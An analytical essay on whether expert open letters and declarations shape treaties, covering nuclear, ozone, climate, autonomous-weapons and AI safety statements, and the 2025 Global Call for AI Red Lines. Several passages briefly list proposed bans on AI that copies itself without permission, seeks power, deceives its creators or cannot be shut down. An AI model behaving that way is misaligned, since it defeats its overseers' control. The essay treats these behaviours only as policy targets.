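| Würzburg report, 1987 | 7 from 4 countries | Specialists | None reported | UNEP called the meeting | Probably helped widen the list of chemicals |
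| Call for Action, 1997 | Over 1,500 from 63 countries | 110 Nobel laureates | None reported | Organiser had briefed President Clinton | No clear trace at Kyoto |
| Letter to the nuclear ban talks, 2017 | Over 3,000 from over 80 countries | 28 Nobel laureates | None reported | None reported | Governments had already decided to negotiate |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Over 350, some from China | 2 Turing Award winners | Heads of 3 leading AI companies | Those 3 had just met Britain's prime minister | Probably helped justify the Bletchley summit |
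| "Managing AI Risks", October 2023 | 24, some from China | 3 Turing Award winners | No heads of leading AI companies | One author advised China's State Council | No trace in the Bletchley Declaration |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 96 experts | 3 Turing Award winners | Companies reviewed drafts | 30 governments nominated advisers | Its risk categories reportedly appear in Chinese law |

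The experts of 1958 and the Würzburg modellers most clearly influenced what governments did, although they were few and mostly unknown to the public. The signatories of 1997 and 2017 included far more laureates from far more countries, but there is no clear sign that they changed the text of either treaty. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since officials tend to ask for advice when they are ready to use it. But if fame or numbers had a large effect, the declarations of 1997 and 2017 should have had more influence.

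### Signatures from rival blocs

Bertrand Russell thought a politically mixed list of signatories was critical to the success of the 1955 manifesto, and Einstein agreed. According to McMaster University, Russell also saw a risk in such a list, because Western readers might dismiss the manifesto if they associated it with pro-Soviet bodies such as the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Some of the scientists who declined to sign became public critics.

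Russell found Communist signatories outside the Soviet Union. Frédéric Joliot-Curie belonged to the French Communist Party, and Leopold Infeld worked in Warsaw. Soviet scientists would not sign, but a Soviet delegation came to a London meeting that August where Russell spoke. Unlike attending, signing would have tied them to a text that Moscow had not approved. Western diplomats could have read a Soviet signature as a sign that Moscow tolerated the text, which made it valuable but probably also impossible to get. Five of the 22 participants at the first Pugwash conference two years later came from Communist countries.

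Researchers have since tried to bridge the divide between China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. Chinese and Western scientists meet for a few days and agree on a joint statement. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels begins an account of the 2024 meeting in Venice with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

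Unlike Russell, the organisers had signatures from both sides from the start. On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, they released a statement with 19 signatories, at least four of whom held posts in mainland China. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, and wanted "red lines" that would force developers to shut down any system that crossed them. They also asked companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, repeating a request from the October paper, which several of them had co-written. British officials had hoped to settle the Bletchley text by 25 October, so the statement came too late to shape it, though one signatory, a former head of the British government's Office for AI,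 might have passed on the ideas earlier.

The statement from the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, had more signatories, with closer ties to government. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 24 signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, British officials, and people from the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance. They proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps to develop weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or deceives its creators. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the meeting's second day, and the officials were enthusiastic.

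Three of the Beijing statement's five red lines, on weapons, deception and self-copying, match the severe risks that ministers recognised in Seoul ten weeks later. This overlap is consistent with the statement having influenced the ministers, but they had several other possible sources. Having Chinese experts sign in Beijing was not enough to get the Chinese government to join the ministers' text.

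A joint statement can also hide disagreement among its signatories. Zhang Hongjiang, a Chinese AI executive, signed the 2023 and 2024 statements, whose signatories asked for a third of research spending to go to safety. In the same month as the Beijing meeting, he publicly supported a minimum of 10% or 15%.

The Chinese signatories may have had more influence at home. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews to explain the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association. This network of Chinese institutions represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and was launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. They argue that including senior Chinese figures in the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. Three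 of the association's leading figures, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan, had signed the Beijing statement.

Their influence had limits. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions, and the association does not test Chinese models. Fu and Xue had strong government connections before they signed anything, so their signatures may reflect influence they already had.

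A mixed list of names does not make a document neutral, either. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global system centred on the UN, which is also the Chinese government's preferred forum. One project leader works in Beijing and the other in Cambridge, but the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, convened the group, and the contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile. The report also criticises export controls on technology, so an American official would probably give more weight to who convened the group than to its co-leader in Cambridge.

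*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua University, 2026) reports on the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. The signatories asked states to coordinate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and warned that people with little technical skill would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, two years after the last round. Xiao works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which also published the article in Chinese. Xiao considers misuse the most likely subject for early progress, and says that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions, including at the International Dialogues. Xiao thinks the main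 remaining obstacle is political. If so, another joint statement will not remove it, but scientists who have met for years can supply proposals once the two governments want them.

### North and South

Signatures from many countries are supposed to show that a finding isn't just one region's view. In *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations*, the political scientist Frank Biermann examined that claim for the large scientific assessments on climate, ozone and biodiversity. He reports that many experts from developing countries found the idea of a "global consensual knowledge" misleading, because the assessments did not always adequately represent Southern views.

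Biermann found that many parts of the assessments were not biased towards either side. In a number of instances, however, the assessments neglected or harmed the South's interests by leaving out information, framing a problem to suit one view of the world, or using one method rather than another. The choice of method can matter even if every number is correct. For example, ranking countries by total current emissions makes India look more responsible for climate change than ranking them by emissions per person. Biermann argues that even limited bias can have a large effect on negotiations, because it strengthens a general suspicion in the South that "international science" can't be taken at face value.

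Biermann's first remedy is to include more experts from developing countries in the assessments. Collecting their signatures is different, because an expert who signs a finished letter has no say in its questions or methods. The 1997 Call for Action had signatories from 63 countries, but an American group organised it mainly to influence an American president.

The UN's scientific panel on AI comes closer to what Biermann recommended, because experts from every region write its reports. This may make its findings more acceptable to poorer countries, though it did not gain US support.

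### Researchers and company founders against autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons tried two kinds of signatory, starting with researchers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that such weapons would become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy, and that a public backlash could damage their field. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), the signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations.

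They published the letter in July, three months after governments discussed the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who helped organise the letter, hoped it would "help move the UN talks along" (Communications of the ACM, 2015).

In August 2017, Walsh released a letter from 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017) describes it as the first joint position by such companies. The accompanying press release called for a ban, but Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious. The founders welcomed a new group of government experts and offered it technical advice in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on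 Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017).

Walsh, who had helped to organise the 2015 letter, said it had pushed the issue up the UN's agenda and helped to start formal talks. Governments agreed to those talks in December 2016, so the letter could have influenced their decision, but they were already discussing the subject when it appeared. By August 2017, only 19 of the 123 countries that approved formal talks had called for a ban.

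The talks still had not produced a treaty nine years later. By 2025 the government experts were working through a draft that included the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The wording resembles the researchers' demand, but campaigners were already talking about human control before the letter.

When governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported as the meeting opened that both countries looked set to resist. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) followed the drafts through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty,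 but the account is detailed enough to compare with the official documents.

A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the key words were in square brackets. Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by 3.30 they were gone. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. The CCW works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

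The founders who signed in 2017 gave up little by signing, because most of them did not make weapons. Governments that wanted autonomous weapons could buy them elsewhere. DuPont's promise in 1988 to stop making CFCs mattered more because DuPont was the largest producer. The heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement were in a stronger position than the founders, because only they could give Britain the access to models it wanted. Industry signatures therefore seem to matter most when the signatories control something that governments either need or want to limit.

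### Counter-petitions

Having many signatures means less when the other side has many too. In June 1992, as the Earth Summit opened in Rio de Janeiro, several hundred scientists and other intellectuals published the Heidelberg Appeal, which warned governments against an irrational environmentalism opposed to scientific and industrial progress. It eventually gathered about 4,000 signatures, including more than 70 from Nobel laureates. Dozens of these laureates also signed a warning about environmental destruction that the Union of Concerned Scientists issued later that year. An official could have cited these same laureates to argue for either more caution about regulation or more urgency about the environment. The appeal came too late to change the Rio climate treaty, because governments had settled its text in May.

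A similar split appeared at Bletchley. In October 2023, while other experts were warning of catastrophe, more than 1,800 people signed a letter arguing that openness makes AI safer. Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated the letter. The signatories feared that governments would treat openly released models mainly as a danger.

Ministers could not have learned from signature counts which group represented expert opinion. Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers and 90% of them favour a policy. The other 10,000 could still produce a petition with 2,000 names, more than the majority would collect if it did not organise one. Many lists also include people from outside the field. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported 20,171 signatures on the autonomous weapons letter, but only 2,981, or about 15%, came from AI and robotics researchers. The total later passed 34,000. The 2023 pause letter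 reached almost 32,000 signatures and the October 2026 letter on containing AI models had about 400, but neither total explains what governments did.

Advocates of openness made more progress when they stopped collecting signatures, if their own account is right. In November 2024, after six weeks of preparation, Mozilla and Columbia gathered more than 45 specialists in San Francisco to write a research agenda on open models and safety. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, say the work informed relevant parts of the Paris summit three months later. Open models did become one of the summit's priorities, but France had chosen its themes in 2024 and had its own leading developer of open models, Mistral, whose representative was among the paper's authors. French officials could confirm or refute the organisers' claim.

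### Does the public trust scientists who campaign?

If famous signatories work by impressing voters, experiments should detect the effect. Researchers from the University of Amsterdam and the University of California San Diego asked more than 2,800 adults, representative of the US population, to read a newspaper-style article about a protest against offshore oil and gas drilling. Only some versions included the detail that scientists had joined or endorsed the protest. According to Scimex's *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests*, this detail did not affect readers' support for the activists or for drilling, or their trust in environmental scientists.

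The experiment rules out large effects better than small ones. Even if the researchers had split the sample into only two groups of 1,400, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of three percentage points, so an effect of that size might have gone undetected. Three points could matter in a close election but would rarely matter at a summit. Readers also saw only one article, whereas campaigns such as Pauling's ran for years.

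These results may not apply to diplomats, many of whom know the scientists personally. The diplomats Katharina Rietig interviewed about the climate talks preferred advisers they already trusted. Ministries can ask their own specialists to check a claim, so they have less need to judge it by who signed it. Diplomats also have instructions, so a delegate who finds a letter convincing may still have to vote against its demands.

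Signatories could matter more or less to diplomats than to the public. A voter in Ohio probably wouldn't notice that a list lacks African scientists, but an Ethiopian negotiator might reject it for that reason. A Nobel laureate's name, however, may impress the voter more than it impresses an official who has met several laureates. The same experiment would be hard to run on negotiators, because there are few of them and they have reasons to hide what persuades them. The US study is therefore better evidence about public pressure than about persuasion inside ministries.

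### Fame and access

Famous names bring attention. Einstein's signature made the 1955 manifesto much bigger news. VentureBeat introduced the October 2023 paper by calling Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton "AI godfathers". The scientists published a revised version in *Science* before the Seoul summit, and its authors included the world's most-cited computer scientist, a Nobel laureate in economics and writers of standard textbooks (University of Oxford, 2024). Governments still did not adopt the laws the scientists asked for.

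Bengio's work as a signatory and as a report chair allows a rough comparison between fame and access, because he was equally famous in both roles. He signed or co-wrote four public warnings in 2023, but they left no identifiable wording in the Bletchley Declaration. As chair of the International AI Safety Report, he worked with advisers from 30 governments, and officials in China reportedly adopted the report's categories. The comparison is imperfect because the report was much longer than the warnings, made no demands, and had two more years to prove useful.

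Fame also affects access. Britain would have been less likely to choose Bengio as chair if he had not won the Turing Award, and his warnings had shown ministers that he cared about the subject. So a well-known scientist may gain influence from signing a letter, even if governments ignore its demands, provided officials later offer them a job. Most other signatories never receive such an offer.

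## Do precise demands work better than general warnings?

Organisers choose a statement's wording as well as its signatories. The 2023 extinction statement called only for a risk to be treated as a priority, while the October paper that year called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Economists have tested part of this choice in laboratory experiments on whether people cooperate more when they know exactly where a danger begins.

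### Games with a danger point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups could prevent a shared disaster by paying into a common pool. Players cooperated just as well when they didn't know how costly the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much they had to pay to prevent it.

Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how exact that knowledge has to be. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emissions cuts. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to avoid the danger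 point, each player lost €15 from a separate €20 that players could not spend on chips. Players announced non-binding pledges before buying their chips.

Suppose the players know that they need 150 chips, and each of them buys 15. Each pays €1 for ten cheap chips and €5 for five expensive ones, and earns €7.50 from the group's 150. A player who bought only the cheap chips would save €5, but the group would have 145 chips, so that player would lose €0.25 in earnings and €15 in the disaster, and end up €10.25 worse off. Nobody gains by cheating while the others keep their word, so the agreement is stable without outside enforcement. The players still have to trust each other at the start, because a player who expects the others to buy nothing has no reason to buy anything.

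If the danger point could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, everyone must buy 20 chips to be sure of avoiding disaster. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1, loses €0.05 in earnings, and raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. The player therefore gains €0.80. The same is true of every expensive chip, so players who care only about their own money will buy none. The group will then have at most 100 chips, which makes disaster certain.

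Barrett and Dannenberg tested five ranges of possible danger points, with ten groups for each. Withholding a chip stops being worthwhile when the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

| Chips needed | Width of range | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
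| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. This suggests that when scientists narrow a wide range, governments may not change what they do until the range becomes very narrow. Groups that face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups that face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews such experiments.

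The players were students with identical payoffs who played for real only once, whereas governments differ in wealth and exposure and meet every year. Scientists also seldom know a danger point precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that polar ice sheets tipped in the past at somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They conclude that climate treaties need enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

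The more important limitation for expert statements is that the number in the game was a real danger point for the players. But a third of research budgets is a policy target, and a government that spends 30% doesn't suddenly lose anything. The experiments are a reason to publish exact danger points where they exist, but they don't show that exact demands work better in general.

### How officials in Paris read a forecast

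Negotiators may also not believe a precise figure. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference how likely warming by 2100 was to fall in each of four ranges. More than half of the policymakers were active negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation. Their median estimate of the chance of staying below 2°C was 8%, although governments at the same conference adopted a goal of "well below" 2°C.

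The policymakers then saw climate models' forecasts for one path of future emissions, based on countries' pledges, and estimated the chances again for that path. About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% didn't move. Overall, their answers stayed closer to their own first estimates than to the models' forecasts. A comparison group of 140 business students began with similar estimates and moved further. Active negotiators moved less than the other policymakers, perhaps because they were wary of departing from their country's position. Bosetti and colleagues add that people who know about disputes over the models could reasonably give them less weight.

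The format of the forecast also affected policymakers' answers. Some saw only the average and the range that covered 90% of the models' results, while others also saw a dot for each model. Those who saw the dots gave answers closer to the forecasts for three of the four temperature bands. The format made no difference to the students' answers.

Negotiators may respond better when they can see what a figure is based on, which a short open declaration has no room to show. This fits the ozone talks, where an analysis using a single American model failed to settle the matter, but Mostafa Tolba could later tell delegates that several models agreed.

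### Breadth against precision

Each extra demand gives someone a reason not to sign. Suppose a statement makes five demands and each potential signatory has an 80% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. Only about a third would accept all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, people who accept one demand tend to accept the others, so the statement would lose fewer signatories, but organisers who want a long list of names still have a reason to keep the text short and general.

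The 2023 warnings about AI fit this pattern, since the one-sentence extinction statement had more than 350 signatories and the detailed October paper had 24 authors. The comparison is imperfect because those 24 people were writing a paper rather than collecting signatures.

A drastic demand can also attract many signatures if it is short. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. About 134,000 people have signed. They didn't have to agree on who would enforce the ban or how to measure consensus.

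Vague demands are harder to negotiate and track than precise ones. A delegate can propose a number, bracket it, lower it or delete it, and outsiders can later see what happened, which isn't possible with a request to make something a priority. A vague goal also makes it easier for governments to declare success. Dannenberg and colleagues note that people judge their own work most generously when they can choose the criteria, and recommend judging climate talks by specific criteria that others can check.

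The table shows what became of eight demands or findings.

| Source | Demand or finding | What governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Control posts that could identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton test | Opened talks on the plan; left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty | Adopted, then dropped |
| Scientific working group on ozone, 1987 | Damage values for seven chemicals | Put all seven values in the Montreal Protocol | Adopted |
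| Environmental groups' ozone statement, 1987 | 85% cut in CFC emissions within five years | Agreed on a 50% cut by 1998 | Weakened |
| Bali declaration, 2007 | Global emissions to peak in 10 to 15 years and halve by 2050 | Wrote "deep cuts" in the main text; kept similar figures, already in use, in the Kyoto track | Weakened |
| IPCC report on 1.5°C, 2018 | Carbon dioxide cut of about 45% by 2030 needed to stay within the limit | Recognised the figure in Glasgow without pledging enough to meet it | Adopted as a finding only |
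| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Acknowledged possible "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley | Weakened |
| "Managing AI Risks", October 2023 | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Supported safety research without naming an amount | Ignored |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Enforceable agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Agreed on none by early December 2026 | Ignored so far |

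All three sets of figures that governments adopted came from scientists whom governments had appointed or commissioned. The exact figures in open declarations had no more success than the extinction statement, so precision alone doesn't explain which demands succeeded. The climate scientist Thomas Stocker says the IPCC's statements are powerful because member governments have formally approved the wording (Stocker, in *Implications of Climate Science for Negotiators*). Governments had approved the 45% figure in this way, but not the one-third demand.

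Governments may also take up a demand years later. The October 2023 paper called for legal liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, neither of which appeared in the Bletchley Declaration. In the Paris declaration of November 2026, as published by Government.nl, policymakers commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, free from fear of retaliation, and recognise the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. Many others had asked for both by then, so we can't credit the paper. But governments have taken up these two demands in some form, and have not yet taken up the paper's one numerical demand.

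### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines combined an exact deadline with a general demand. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, announced it on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed it, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Its backers included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also signed. By mid-2026 the list had grown to more than 300 people. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran the campaign.

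The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers define red lines as bans on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Their website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, gives examples such as letting AI decide on nuclear launches or building systems that can copy themselves without permission. But the campaign does not endorse any particular red line, and the organisers want scientists and diplomats to define them together.

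The Global Call did not list specific red lines, and there are good reasons for that. Governments are more likely to see a list as legitimate if they help to write it, and signatories who worry about mass surveillance may not care much about self-copying models. However, without a list, a delegate who supported the call had no specific wording to propose. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had proposed five specific red lines, which made it possible to compare their proposals with the ministers' text in Seoul.

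The organisers did suggest a series of steps, which we can compare with what happened.

| Suggested step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Governments endorse the first red lines at the India summit, February 2026 | They stressed voluntary measures by industry |
| The UN panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | Its September brief covered loss of control and the Hugging Face breach |
| The Geneva dialogue in July produces an outcome document that sets out red lines | The co-chairs published a summary that governments had not negotiated, and red lines were not among its four areas of agreement |
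| By the end of 2026, a UN resolution invites treaty negotiations or a group of ministers launches them | In September, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution; in November, the Paris signatories set no shared limits |

The leaders' call in September came closest to the campaign's aim because it raised the idea of convening states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The leaders didn't say what the thresholds would be or what would happen after the meeting.

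One of the campaign's examples is a ban on developing AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. The Paris declaration includes a weak version of this, in which developers promised to be able to halt the models they run themselves, even in training or in-house use. The promise doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and it doesn't prohibit anyone from building a system. The idea is also older than the campaign, whose organisers trace it to a set of guidelines from 2018.

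It is not certain which governments signed the declaration in Paris. The Canadian list has six, and the Dutch government's copy has nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. CeSIA, one of the campaign's organisers, criticised the declaration.

Two weeks later, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was mainly an appeal for governments and investors to spend more on AI capacity in poorer countries. If governments do what Guterres asked, they will have a framework almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and it may not contain any red lines.

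When the campaign began, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned that the signatories faced "an uphill battle". They had given governments about 15 months. Governments have negotiated treaties faster than that, including the Montreal Protocol and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but in both cases they had already decided to negotiate. In September 2025 no talks on red lines were under way, so the deadline could not speed them up. It did let outsiders check the campaign's progress, which the extinction statement never did.

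### When the number turns out to be wrong

The 5-kiloton estimate of 1958 shows the danger of relying on an exact figure. After new tests contradicted it, opponents of a test ban could say that the promised controls would not work. New data could not have undermined Linus Pauling's petition in the same way, because the petition contained no estimate of what monitoring could achieve.

Scientists can protect themselves by giving a range, but the threshold games suggest that a wide range loses much of the effect of an exact figure. A better solution is to agree in advance on how to revise the number. The ozone negotiators did this by putting partly provisional damage values in a treaty that they could adjust after new assessments. The 1958 experts had no such arrangement, so the Soviet side could treat any revision as a breach of the agreement.

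An exact limit on AI capabilities could become outdated even if the original measurement was correct. Suppose governments had set a limit in September 2025 at four times the length of the software tasks that the best agents could then complete. If that length doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimated, agents would have reached the limit in 8 to 14 months, before the campaign's deadline. This may be a reason to ban specific behaviours, such as unauthorised self-copying, because such bans do not depend on how capable the best models are.

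### Numbers that governments already wanted

Governments may adopt an expert's number because they already liked it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) point out that the 2009 Copenhagen Accord attributed the 2°C limit to "the scientific view". Yet the limit came from EU ministers, not the IPCC. Scientists can also adjust their demands to what governments will accept, as the Bali signatories may have done with their deadline for emissions to peak.

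The influence of expert demands is hard to detect. If governments had adopted the one-third demand, the experts' influence would have been easy to trace, because no government was known to favour that figure. That is also one reason none adopted it. Governments are more likely to adopt figures close to what they already want, but it is then harder to tell whether the experts influenced them.

The ozone damage values are the best exception. Governments had strong views on which chemicals to control, but there is no sign that any preferred a particular figure for the damage done by a kilogram of CFC-115. Negotiators needed a value and had no position to defend, so scientists could supply 0.6.

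Experts who endorse a number that some governments already favour could still affect the outcome if other governments favour a different number and the endorsement decides between them. To show this, a historian would need drafts that still contained both numbers when the experts published, and evidence that delegates dropped one because of what the experts wrote. The Baku climate finance talks came close to being such a case, because Brazil proposed the same figures as the economists, but only Brazil's delegates could say whether the economists influenced them.
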